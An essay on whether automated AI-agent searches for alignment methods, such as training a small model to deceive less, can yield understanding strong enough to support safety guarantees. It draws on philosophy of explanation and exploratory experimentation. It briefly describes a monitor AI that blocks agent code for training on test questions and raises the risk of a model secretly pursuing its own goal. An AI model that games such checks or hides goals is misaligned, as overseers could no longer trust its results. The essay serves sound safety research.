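# Can purely empirical automated search produce understanding safe enough to rely on?

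## What automated empirical search is, and the argument against relying on it

Automated empirical search improves something by trial and error, with a computer running the trials. A program proposes a change, measures the result, keeps the change if the measurement is good enough, and proposes another. Engineers have used such searches for years to tune designs and software. In 2026 several research teams applied them to AI safety, with AI agents (language models that can run code and use tools on their own) proposing the changes. Their work raises a question for both engineering and the philosophy of science: can a method that scored best in such a search, perhaps for reasons nobody knows, support a claim that an AI system is safe to rely on?

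One of these searches concerned deception. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for a training method that would make Gemma-2-2B, a small, openly available language model, less likely to state things it knows to be false when under pressure. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model from Anthropic. Each agent began by reading a shared survey of published methods and a leaderboard of what the other agents had tried. It ranked a few ideas, described the most promising one in a short paper and wrote a program to carry it out. A second AI system, the monitor, read the code and blocked it if it broke the rules, for instance by training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The program then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.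 A separate evaluator returned a score, the agent posted the score and code to a forum, and the cycle began again. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and the winning method was the best of roughly 150 that were scored.

The score itself is simple arithmetic. For each set of test questions, the evaluator works out how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

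The baseline is the untrained model's result and the optimum is a perfect one. If the model starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7, with 1 as the maximum, the method has closed half the gap. The evaluator then combines the fractions from three to five sets of questions by taking their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n fractions. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method cannot win by doing very well on two sets if it makes no progress on the third. A method also fails outright if the trained model has become clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

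The loop can be much simpler than this. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes a system that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built in March 2026. One agent edited 630 lines of code for training a small language model, trying to make the training faster. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy argued that a swarm of agents could search for improvements in any quantity that can be evaluated efficiently, or that has a proxy that can. Critics replied that AI companies had long used automated searches of this kind. Those older systems mostly relied on random variation or on evolutionary algorithms, which mutate the best candidates so far, whereas Karpathy's agent could read research papers and form hypotheses about what to try.

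### What makes a search purely empirical

An agent that reads papers brings existing knowledge, including theory, into its search when it decides what to try. In the blog version of the deception study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods their agents proposed against sycophancy (a model giving in to a user's mistaken belief) followed a single published technique.

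The selection step is empirical because the leaderboard ranks methods by score, so a well-reasoned method loses to a baffling one that scores higher. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write down its method and motivation before training, and a monitor rejected any write-up that did not match the code. But nothing in the procedure tested whether the stated motivation explained the score. A search is purely empirical if it proposes candidates, measures each one and keeps the best scorers without requiring an explanation of why they score well.

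That definition allows a good deal of intelligence inside the loop. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) compares two ways of deciding what to try next in research on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. Evolutionary search treats each idea as a black box "scored solely by outcome". If a training run fails because the updates to the model grow too large, such a search may abandon the whole line of ideas. A language-model agent can read the training logs, find the fault, change a setting and run the experiment again. The agent has then explained the failure, at least well enough to fix it. But such local explanations may not add up to knowing why the winning method works, and the selection rule does not require that knowledge.

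### Scores, tests and guarantees

A *candidate* is whatever the search tries out, which in these cases is a training method. Its *score* is the number used to decide whether to keep it. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking the answers, which may be applied mechanically or by another language model.

Almost every safety benchmark is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the property people care about. Developers want a model that does not deceive its users, but they can only count how often it gives false answers to the questions in a benchmark such as MASK, which supplied the scores in the deception search. That count may not reflect how often the model deceives users, and Chen and colleagues describe all their evaluations as "only proxies for deployment misalignment".

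A *held-out test* is an evaluation that the researchers keep away from the search and use afterwards to check whether its results carry over. It is needed partly because scores are noisy, so the highest of 150 scores will tend to overstate how good the method is. For deception, the held-out test was DeceptionBench, which presents the model with a different kind of incentive to deceive. A test stops being held out once someone uses it to make choices. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmarks to pick which of the leading methods to examine further, so they treated a third evaluation, Petri, as the real test. Petri is an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries over several turns to draw out bad behaviour. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and conceded that their test set had in effect become part of the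 search.

*Operating conditions* are the situations a system encounters in use, which may differ from every test. A deployed agent may work for days, with real tools, for users trying to trick it. Chen and colleagues note that some of the harder failures may appear only in work that long, so a search built on half-hour training runs and static benchmarks would not find them.

*Alignment* means that an AI system reliably acts as its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. It therefore depends partly on behaviour that, by definition, nobody has recorded. A *guarantee* is a justified claim that, under stated operating conditions, failure is impossible or rarer than a stated bound. One example, if someone could justify it, would be "This model will deceive its user in fewer than one conversation in a million when it answers questions about household appliances." "This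 method closed 85% of the gap on MASK" is not a guarantee, even if true, because it sets no bound on failure in use.

### Why the question is pressing

By late 2026 AI agents were doing a large share of the work in AI laboratories. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI also announced that it had an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic also gives each new model a small search problem, in which the model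 repeatedly rewrites and times the code that trains a small AI system, trying to make it run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

Safety research is moving the same way. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an agent that reduces safety failures in language models with very little human help. Chen and colleagues let a weaker Claude model design training data for an unfinished version of a stronger one. Cost is an obvious attraction, since they estimate that an automated researcher costs about $4 an hour and they paid their human researchers $150. OpenAI says it is building an automated AI researcher partly because it expects the system could also do alignment research. In the same document, the company admits that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems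 develop their own successors.

Some safety work doesn't suit an automated search loop. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) recommends giving agents the "number-go-up tasks", those with a numerical result that anyone can easily check, and leaving people to decide which numbers are worth raising. The post lists several problems that are hard to turn into such a number, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which is the sort of question a safety guarantee would have to answer.

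### The argument

The case against relying on purely empirical search has four premises.

1. Selection by score gives evidence only about conditions like those measured.
2. An alignment guarantee must cover conditions that developers have not measured, or cannot safely measure.
3. Only understanding why a method works justifies extending a claim about it to those conditions.
4. Purely empirical search does not produce that understanding.

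It follows that such a search cannot by itself provide an alignment guarantee for the methods it produces. Those methods may still work, perhaps even everywhere. Someone might also study a winning method and discover why it succeeds, but the justification would then come from that later study. The argument needs all four premises, so refuting any one of them is enough to defeat it.

Premise 1 depends on what the word "like" means. Wen and colleagues took two methods that their agents had found using chat data and tried them on mathematics and computer code. One worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), made results on code worse. No one could have predicted this difference from the chat scores. A critic of the premise would say that scores can be evidence about cases far from those tested, because the methods that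 Chen and colleagues report also held up on withheld benchmarks, in open-ended audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The support for premise 2 comes largely from *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Researchers cannot directly observe whether a very capable AI would cause serious harm if it had the chance without giving it that chance. They therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and must judge how far the results apply to the system they intend to release. In most sciences later experience exposes a bad judgement of this kind, but in alignment that experience could be the catastrophe itself. Bowkis and colleagues seek a well-calibrated estimate of the probability that the next system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own, rather than a guarantee,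 but even that estimate requires extrapolating beyond what anyone has safely observed. Some failures also have no benchmark yet, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Against premise 2, an optimist would say that developers can release systems gradually, starting where mistakes do little harm, and can "see what breaks, fix it, and try again," which is how Anthropic says most AI progress happens.

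In premise 3, understanding something means knowing why it works in enough detail to predict what would happen if conditions changed. The method that failed on code, for example, relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics. A researcher who knew both facts could have predicted the failure without running the experiment, but the chat score alone would not have been enough. Bowkis and colleagues make a related point about training agents on easy tasks in the hope that they will then do well on tasks nobody can mark. They give two ways to justify that hope. One is a theoretical and empirical understanding of generalisation (how behaviour learned in one setting carries over to another) detailed enough to predict the outcome, and the other is to get better at evaluating the hard tasks themselves. Opponents of premise 3 would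 dispute the word "only", since they would say that a mathematical proof or a long record of reliability can also justify the extension, as when doctors prescribe a drug whose action they cannot explain.

Premise 4 seems to follow from the definition, since there is no evident reason why a search that never requires an explanation would produce one. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* contains the same complaint about modern AI engineering as a whole, that it builds and trains enormous networks without trying to understand minds. Wen and colleagues found their agents' ideas understandable, and quicker to check than to invent. They expect this to change if agents optimise for outcomes alone, at which point "science is no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". But a search can produce more than its selection rule requires. Someone who rejects premise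 4 would point to the hundreds of write-ups and failed trials that the loop leaves behind, and to Joe Carlsmith's argument in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) that automated researchers can run experiments on generalisation and transparency too.

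## What it means to understand why something works

Premises 3 and 4 both rely on the idea of understanding, which so far has meant grasping why something works well enough to say what would happen if conditions changed. Philosophers of science disagree about what understanding requires, and an automated search could meet some of their standards more easily than others. People also tend to confuse understanding with predicting, controlling or explaining an outcome.

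### Predicting, controlling, explaining and understanding a tide

A harbour master who records the time and height of every high water will notice patterns after some months. On most coasts high water comes about 50 minutes later each day, and the largest tides arrive soon after a new or full moon. With enough records, the harbour master can predict the coming year's tides in a table accurate enough to bring ships in safely. Nobody needs to know why the sea rises in order to make or use the table.

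Being able to predict the tide from a table does not make it possible to control the tide, since changing the figures in the table does not change the sea. A dock-keeper can learn by trial and error to keep ships in the dock afloat as the water outside falls, by shutting the gates at high water. In *Explanation*, a survey of theories of the subject, the philosopher James Woodward discusses a barometer, which likewise predicts the weather without controlling it. Low atmospheric pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so the reading predicts the storm, but forcing the needle upwards would not prevent it. Woodward adds that many other causal arrangements would produce the same statistics, including one in which the barometer affected the weather.

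To explain the tide is to state what it depends on. In Newton's theory, the Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on its centre, and harder on the centre than on the far side. The difference stretches the oceans into two bulges, and the turning Earth carries most coasts through both of them in a little over a day. For a body of mass M at distance d, the stretching force is proportional to

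M / d³

The Sun has about 27 million times the Moon's mass but is about 390 times as far away. Dividing 27 million by 390³ gives roughly 0.46, so the Sun's tidal force is a little under half the Moon's. The two forces line up at new and full moon, which is why the largest tides occur around then.

Someone could memorise all this without being able to use it. A person who understands the tides can apply the explanation to unrecorded cases. If the Moon were half as far away, its tidal force would be eight times as strong. If there were no Moon, the Sun's smaller tides would remain, and high water would come at about the same hour every day. The harbour master's table has no entry for either case. The table would also fail in the more ordinary case of engineers building a barrage across the estuary, because all its records come from a harbour of a different shape. An engineer who knew how tides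 travel through channels of different depths and widths could at least estimate the new heights before construction began.

In its own harbour, though, the table is more accurate than Newton's formula, which leaves out the shape of the coast and the depth of the sea. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, count Newton's account of the tides among the deep explanations in science, but note that accuracy and explanatory depth can conflict. A search that keeps whatever scores best can therefore keep the table and discard the theory.

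### What the main accounts require

In the mid-twentieth century, Carl Hempel proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from laws of nature and the circumstances, which shows that the event was to be expected. Woodward recounts two well-known counterexamples. We can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, but the shadow does not explain the height. We can also deduce that John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills, will not become pregnant, because it is true that no man who takes them becomes pregnant, but the pills do not explain why he won't.

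Woodward's diagnosis is that the outcome in these cases would have been the same if the supposed cause had been different. Jones would not have become pregnant without the pills either. A real explanation conveys what philosophers call counterfactual dependence, meaning how the outcome would have changed if its causes had changed. Hitchcock and Woodward illustrate this with an equation for the height of a particular plant:

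height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + unknown factors

The equation explains something about this plant if extra water or fertiliser would change its height by roughly the amount the equation gives, even though the equation is nothing like a law of nature and may be wrong about other plants. But the explanation is shallow, because the equation would fail if a gardener poured on all the water on the last day of the growing season, or used a hose strong enough to damage the plant. A theory of the plant's physiology would go deeper because it would continue to hold in such cases.

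On this account, how deep an explanation is depends largely on the range of changes under which its central relation stays true. Galileo's law of falling bodies, h = 4.9t² in metres and seconds, works near the Earth's surface but not on Mars. Newton's laws work in both places because they include the planet's mass and radius as variables. Hitchcock and Woodward distinguish this kind of generality from merely applying to more objects. A neural circuit found in both snails and humans need not be any more robust to an experimenter's interference than one found in a single species of snail. Similarly, Chen and colleagues showed that their winning methods also worked on larger models, but that result alone does not show what the success depends on.

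Hitchcock and Woodward also describe a formula that is right at many points and explains nothing. Suppose that someone has tested Galileo's law at 1, 2 and 3 metres, and proposes this instead:

h + (h − 1)(h − 2)(h − 3) = 4.9t²

At each of the tested heights the extra term is zero, so the formula gives the correct time. At 10 metres the term is 9 × 8 × 7 = 504, and the formula predicts a fall of about ten seconds, whereas the true time is 1.4 seconds. Repeating the tests at the same three heights would never expose the mistake. Hitchcock and Woodward therefore require an explanatory relation to hold throughout some range around the actual values. A safety benchmark likewise tests only scattered points, so a high score doesn't show what happens between them.

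Even so, a search by score does better on this account than premise 4 suggests. Each experiment in the search changes how a model learns and measures the result. If the model scores 0.7 with a method and 0.4 without it, the researchers know what the score would have been without the method. That is closer to a single causal claim than to a general relation. Hitchcock and Woodward contrast the bare statement that the charge on a wire caused the electric field nearby with Coulomb's law, which gives the field for any amount of charge. A leaderboard is a collection of such bare statements. A winning method may also combine a dozen changes, some of them as irrelevant as Jones's pills.

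Henk de Regt, in *Scientific understanding*, identifies understanding with a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. His main requirement is that the theory be intelligible, which in the physical sciences means that scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". Someone who sees at once that a nearer Moon would mean higher tides meets this test. Intelligibility depends on the skills of the people using the theory, so a theory can be intelligible to one group and not another. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) proposes applying the same criteria to machines, which raises the possibility that an AI doing research could understand a method that its human supervisors do not.

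De Regt's approach can also be used to test understanding. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) builds on it and proposes asking people what-if questions about changes in a technology's surroundings and in its design. For example, a researcher who understood a training method could say what would happen if the model were larger, or if someone left out the third step.

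Kareem Khalifa thinks de Regt's standard is too easy to meet. On his own account, people understand why something happens to the extent that their grasp of it approaches knowledge of a correct explanation, so they need both a true account and good evidence for it. In his review of de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khalifa notes that de Regt accepts that shadows explain the heights of flagpoles in some contexts. He also objects that a just-so story can be intelligible, consistent and in line with the data without giving any understanding. This objection matters for automated research because the rationale an agent writes for a high-scoring method could be clear, plausible and false.

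Many scientific models contain deliberate falsehoods, however, which is a problem for the view that understanding requires truth. The simplest theory of the tides imagines an Earth covered entirely by a deep ocean that responds instantly to the Moon. Catherine Elgin argues that such models convey understanding even though they are false, so understanding cannot consist only of true beliefs. De Regt likewise points out that scientists often gain understanding from models that are highly unrealistic or even fictional. Collin Rice, in *Understanding Realism*, replies that a model can be inaccurate throughout and still give people true understanding, because they learn correct information from it about what would happen in other circumstances. The ocean-covered Earth is a fiction, but the theory correctly implies that a nearer Moon would raise larger tides.

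Rice's reply seems right for a safety guarantee. Developers could rely on a simplified explanation of why a training method works if the details it simplifies make no difference to the method's effect in the conditions they care about. If the explanation led them to wrong predictions about those conditions, they could not rely on it, however easy it was to understand.

### Opaque models and link uncertainty

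Scientists already make discoveries with models that nobody fully understands. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the strength of what can be hundreds of millions of connections between them. Its designers choose the layout and the training procedure but usually cannot say what each connection does. People might naturally suspect that a model they do not understand cannot give them an understanding of the world.

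In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan argues that this suspicion is largely mistaken. She thinks the main obstacle to understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to explain. She begins with a simple model that Thomas Schelling used to study why so many populations are segregated. He placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square, and he continued until no coin needed to move. The coins ended up in separate clusters.

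Schelling's model gives what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. It shows that mild individual preferences could produce segregation even without institutional racism, but not that they did so in any real city. To show that, researchers needed evidence about how people actually choose where to live, and they got limited evidence only many years later. Tracing the path of every coin in the model or rewriting the program in another language would not have taught anyone more about real cities. Sullivan calls such hidden details implementation black boxes and thinks they are often harmless. For example, a climate scientist whose program calculates factorials does not need to know which standard method it uses. Sullivan accepts that a black box is a problem when it hides everything except the inputs and outputs. But neural networks are less opaque than that, because people know how they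 trained and tested them and can use tools that highlight which parts of an image most affected the answer.

Sullivan then compares three networks that she regards as equally opaque. Deep Patient, which researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, predicted 78 medical conditions 15% more accurately than competing models. Yet it predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, which should have been easy. Its designers suspected that routine screening had made the diabetes tests uninformative, and Sullivan takes this to suggest that the network partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the development of disease. A second network classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so they can use this network to understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least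 for the mainly white patients in its training data.

The third network looked at pairs of dating-site photographs of white Americans and judged which person was gay. With five images per person, it was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they acknowledged that the network also picked up grooming styles and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones. If the three networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding, something other than opacity must explain the difference. Sullivan argues that it is the strength of the evidence outside the model.

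This comparison is good evidence that links matter, but weaker evidence that opacity doesn't. Two cars with the same engine fault may travel different distances because one has more fuel, and the fault may still be limiting both. *Do ML models represent their targets?*, a later paper by Sullivan, lists Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart among those who disagree with her. They argue partly that the comparison cannot establish that opacity doesn't matter. They also reject the analogy with factorials. A programmer who hides the details of a factorial routine still knows exactly what it computes, whereas nobody has a short description of what a trained network computes. A network that takes black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, or about 10²³⁶, and researchers can check only a tiny fraction of them.

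Räz and Beisbart's central objection concerns what counts as understanding. They accept that an accurate network gives some grasp of a subject, since it may suggest hypotheses to investigate and show which things in the world go together. But *explanatory* understanding, or knowing why something happens, requires something close to the actual explanation. Deep Patient shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records, without offering even a possible explanation of the disorder. People who do not know why a network generalises also cannot rule out that it succeeds for the wrong reasons. One model for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital had learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals had given those patients more intensive care, so sending them home because of the prediction would have been dangerous.

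Sullivan could treat the asthma case as a problem with the link, since the pattern in the data did not match the biology. Räz and Beisbart answer that finding out which features a network uses, and how it combines them for any input, means learning about the network itself. They seem to be right about this, because even if outside evidence shows that asthma is a risk, we still need knowledge of the model to tell whether it counts asthma as one.

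Sara Pernille Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues instead that people lack knowledge of the causes behind the patterns a machine learning model has found. She calls this *mechanism uncertainty*. Schelling's model had a clear mechanism but an uncertain connection with real cities, whereas a machine learning model's connection with the world is comparatively firm because the model comes from real data. Jensen therefore compares machine learning models with phenomenological models, such as tide tables, which describe regularities in observations without supplying the mechanism that produces them. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, draw the same comparison because people who build machine learning models make little use of theory from the field they are studying. More data of the same kind may not reveal the mechanism.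 McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that in the complex settings where machine learning does best, many incompatible mechanisms usually fit the observations equally well.

An automated search for safety methods faces both kinds of uncertainty. Researchers applied the winning method against deception to a real model and measured the result, so there is little doubt that it raised the score. It is unclear why it did so (mechanism uncertainty) and whether the score has much to do with deception in ordinary use (link uncertainty). Resolving one of these uncertainties would not resolve the other.

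### When the object of study is an AI model

Sullivan distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand something else, and she defends opacity only for the second. She says hidden details can prevent people from understanding how the model itself works, but this is often acceptable to a doctor who wants to understand melanoma rather than the model.

Alignment researchers study the network itself. They might ask why a language model stopped stating falsehoods after a certain kind of training, and whether it would start again under stronger pressure. Both questions are about the behaviour of an opaque model, so understanding the phenomenon is very nearly the same as understanding the model. The doctor can make up for not understanding the network by drawing on a century of research on skin cancer, but nobody has comparable independent knowledge about the dispositions of a model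 that finished training last week. So even if Sullivan is right about science in general, her argument offers little reassurance about alignment.

Understanding why a model works does not require researchers to decipher every connection in the network. Sullivan's point about levels still holds, since an explanation of segregation can leave out the path of any individual coin. A researcher might explain a model's honesty by showing that training rewarded it for reporting its own best guess, and that it reports that guess whether or not anyone checks. This would be a high-level claim about the network's internal workings, and it could be true without an account of every number involved. The opacity of the model people intend to use matters, but the opacity of the agents running the search does not, because a method found by an unreadable system is as open to investigation as any other.

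Researchers sometimes try to get around this opacity by building a simpler model of the network, such as a short list of rules that gives nearly the same answers. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) compares these surrogates with the toy models of science, and notes that a surrogate represents another model rather than something in the world. There is therefore also link uncertainty between the surrogate and the network. The rules are easy to understand, but researchers still need evidence that they match the network's behavior, especially on untested inputs.

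### How much understanding premise 3 needs

Most of these accounts allow for degrees of understanding. On Khalifa's account, understanding depends on how close someone comes to knowing an explanation. Hitchcock and Woodward propose that a relation explains nothing if it survives no relevant change, and that explanations above this minimum can be more or less deep. Premise 3 would be far too strong if it required developers to know a complete mechanism before extending any claim beyond their tests. People who know the plant equation can reasonably predict the effect of slightly more water without knowing any botany.

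How much understanding is needed depends on the operating conditions the guarantee covers. For a system that answers questions about household appliances, it might be enough to know how the method's effect varies with the length of a conversation and the persistence of the user. An agent that works for days, with access to money and other people's computers, could face a much wider variety of situations, including opportunities for harm that never arose in testing. A claim about such an agent would need a much deeper explanation, in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense of one that stays true under a wider range of changes.

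Developers must also know the limits of the relation. The plant equation might happen to hold in next year's drought, but the equation alone can't show whether it will. A physiologist who knows how roots take up water can say roughly when it will stop working. Wen and colleagues' method failed on code because it relies on the strong model's untrained guesses, and the same explanation applies to other subjects where those guesses are poor. It does not predict how the method would work with a model whose guesses are excellent but which has some reason to misreport them, since nobody has established what would happen in that case.

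Premise 3 therefore requires more than an intelligible story, though not a full theory of neural networks. Developers need correct answers to what-if questions under all the conditions the guarantee covers, as well as evidence that the answers are correct and evidence of where they stop holding. Meeting De Regt's criteria is not enough, because an explanation could meet them and still be false. Idealised models are acceptable where their errors do not change the answers. The word "only" in the premise can still be challenged, notably by computational reliabilism, the view that evidence of an opaque algorithm's reliability can justify its output. Sullivan also leaves open how the consequences of a mistake should affect judgements about understanding, which philosophers call the problem of inductive risk.

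Stating premise 3 this way makes it easier to defend but makes premise 4 harder to defend. Hitchcock and Woodward don't restrict how a relation is discovered. A gardener could learn how height depends on water by varying the water and measuring the plants, with no theory of growth. If a search did the same for a training method, removing its parts one at a time and changing the conditions under which it ran, it could produce some of the understanding that premise 3 requires. A loop that only ranks complete methods by score doesn't need to run those experiments, since the losing variations would never reach the top of the leaderboard.

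## Exploratory experiments: learning without a guiding theory

Scientists in a new field often work like the gardener who varies the water without a theory of growth. Philosophers paid little attention to this way of working for most of the twentieth century because they thought of experiments mainly as tests of theories. In 1997 the historians and philosophers of science Friedrich Steinle and Richard Burian independently published accounts of *exploratory experimentation*, which both used to mean systematic experimenting without the direction of a specific theory of the object under study. Steinle's *Entering New Fields* (1997) argued that the immense importance of such work for knowledge had been neglected. If he is right, premise 4 needs care, because a search can start without a theory and still end in understanding.

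### Steinle's guidelines

Steinle found that the experimenters he studied followed recognisable guidelines rather than trying things at random. They began by systematically varying many features of the set-up and recording what happened to the effect. Some changes made no difference, some strengthened or weakened the effect, and some abolished it, so the experimenters could separate the conditions the effect required from those that merely modified it. Next they looked for stable rules, usually of the form "if this, then that". Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, describes a further step from Steinle's account, in which the experimenter builds an arrangement containing only the required conditions, so that the rule is easy to see.

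Often the existing vocabulary cannot express the rule, and the experimenter has to form new concepts. In the early eighteenth century Charles Dufay found that electrified objects sometimes attract and sometimes repel each other. He could state a rule for this only by distinguishing two kinds of electricity. Objects with the same kind repel each other, and objects with different kinds attract. Dufay did not need to know what electricity was to make this distinction. Steinle insists on separating concepts, empirical laws and theories in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), the introduction to his book on the origins of electrodynamics, because classifying effects by their observed behaviour is different from proposing a hidden cause.

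Burian's example is the biologist Jean Brachet, who tried between 1938 and 1952 to find out where and when nucleic acids, such as DNA, appear in cells. Beauchemin and Staley, in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, stress how much of this work consisted of checking one technique against another. If several methods placed a substance in the same part of the cell, researchers could agree that they were tracking the same thing while still disagreeing about what it did.

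### Ampère's swimmer

In July 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a wire connected to a battery deflects a nearby compass needle. Researchers across Europe easily repeated the experiment but struggled to describe it. They were used to forces that pull bodies together or push them apart, but this needle turned crosswise to the wire. The apparatus consisted of a battery, a wire and a needle, yet a description of one arrangement often took half a page and did not apply to any other.

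André-Marie Ampère, a professor of mathematics in Paris, took up the problem that September. He used an astatic needle, mounted so that the Earth's magnetism could not turn it. Karaca (2016), in *A case study in experimental exploration*, quotes Steinle's list of what Ampère varied: the battery's strength and polarity, and the needle's material, length and, above all, position relative to the wire.

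The results are confusing in ordinary spatial terms. Suppose the wire carries current from south to north. A needle under the wire turns its north pole to the west, and a needle above the wire turns it to the east. Reversing the battery reverses both. If the needle is beside the wire and free to tilt, it tips up or down instead. A table could list all of these results, but it would have no entry for a wire held at a slant.

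Ampère asked his readers to imagine a swimmer lying along the wire and facing the needle, with the current entering at his feet and leaving at his head. The needle's north pole always turns to the swimmer's left. When the needle is below the wire, he looks down and his left hand points west. When it is above, he looks up and his left hand points east. The rule covers every entry in the table and the slanting wire.

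"Left of the current" was a new concept, and it depended on another, a current with a direction. The batteries of the time were Volta's piles, which Blondel and Benseghir (2017) describe as stacks of zinc and silver discs separated by board soaked in salted or acidified water. Ampère laid a compass on the pile, saw the needle turn there too, and concluded that the same current flowed round the whole circuit, including the battery.

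His theory came afterwards. The picture of the swimmer led him to suppose that electric currents circling inside the Earth cause its magnetism, and then that tiny circular currents cause all magnetism. He tested the idea by passing currents through two spirals of wire, which attracted each other when the currents ran in the same direction and repelled each other when they ran in opposite directions. Within about three weeks of starting, he had stopped exploring and was looking for a mathematical law of the force between currents.

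A year later Michael Faraday, then a laboratory assistant in London, examined arrangements that Ampère had left unfinished and discovered that a magnetic pole will circle continuously round a wire. He treated this rotation as the simple case and tried to explain the other motions in terms of it. Ampère's successors explained these effects by forces acting at a distance between small elements of current, while Faraday explained them by lines of force filling the space between. The dispute lasted for much of the century, but anyone could use the swimmer rule without knowing which side was right.

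The rule therefore provides some understanding in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, since people can use it to correctly answer what-if questions about many untried arrangements. It also has limits that nobody could have worked out from the rule alone. For example, nothing in it suggested that magnetism affects light, which Faraday discovered later.

### How much theory an explorer can use

Ampère had almost no theory to work with, but scientists also explore in fields that have plenty. Franklin's *Exploratory Experiments* (2005) compares two studies of yeast. In the early 1980s, Lynna Hereford and her collaborators investigated how yeast cells regulate histones, the proteins around which DNA winds. They used the Northern blot, which measures one kind of messenger RNA (the copy of a gene from which a cell makes a protein) at a time. A single measurement could take more than a day, so the team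 needed a good reason to choose histones. Their reason was earlier evidence that histone levels change as a cell prepares to divide. Two decades of such work identified about 100 genes whose activity varies with the cell cycle.

In 1998 Paul Spellman and his colleagues looked for yeast genes whose activity rises and falls with the cell cycle. They used DNA microarrays, glass slides that measure the RNA from virtually every gene at once. They collected about 400,000 measurements and found about 800 such genes. Then they compared the stretches of DNA that control those genes and found similarities that might explain why the genes behave alike. The philosopher Laura Franklin calls the microarray a "wide" instrument. Spellman's team relied on a theoretical background, the general biology that gave them reason to measure RNA levels, but they did not use a local theory, meaning a theory about particular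 genes, to decide where to look. In Franklin's view, wide instruments make exploration efficient because a scientist who can measure everything does not need a hypothesis to choose what to measure.

Kenneth Waters made a similar point in 2007 when he described exploratory experiments as theory-informed but not theory-driven. Scientists may use a great deal of theory to build their instruments and prepare their samples, but they do not use a theory of the phenomenon to restrict their attention to a few possible findings.

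In *Rethinking the Role of Theory in Exploratory Experimentation*, Colaço thinks that even local theories can direct exploration. His example is transcranial magnetic stimulation. Researchers apply magnetic pulses to part of the brain and watch for changes in behaviour. They need some theory of that part of the brain to judge whether the technique suits it and to interpret the results. That theory is an auxiliary hypothesis, which the experimenters rely on but are not trying to test. Colaço's account fits automated research better than Franklin's does. An agent that takes its first idea from a published theory of sycophancy may still be exploring, depending on what it does with the idea.

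Elliott classifies exploratory experiments by their aim, by the role that theory plays in them and by how the experimenters vary conditions. His own case is the study of how very small particles harm living things. Toxicologists had traditionally found that harm is roughly proportional to the mass of the dose. With nanoparticles they found that a smaller mass could be just as harmful, or more so, if its total surface was larger. For spheres of density ρ and radius r,

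surface area / mass = 3 / (ρr)

so particles 20 nanometres across have ten times as much surface per gram as particles of the same material 200 nanometres across. Researchers who had simply ranked materials by harm per gram might have produced an accurate ranking of their samples without ever noticing that they were measuring the dose in the wrong way.

Wolfgang Pietsch (2015), in *Aspects of Theory-Ladenness in Data-Intensive Science*, extends the comparison to algorithms that find patterns in large data sets. He examines classification trees, which sort cases through a series of tests, and non-parametric regression, which fits a curve without assuming its general shape. Both depend on theory to frame the question, because somebody must decide what to predict and which variables to record. But neither requires an assumption about the phenomenon's causal structure, and Pietsch likens them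 to exploratory experiments in this respect.

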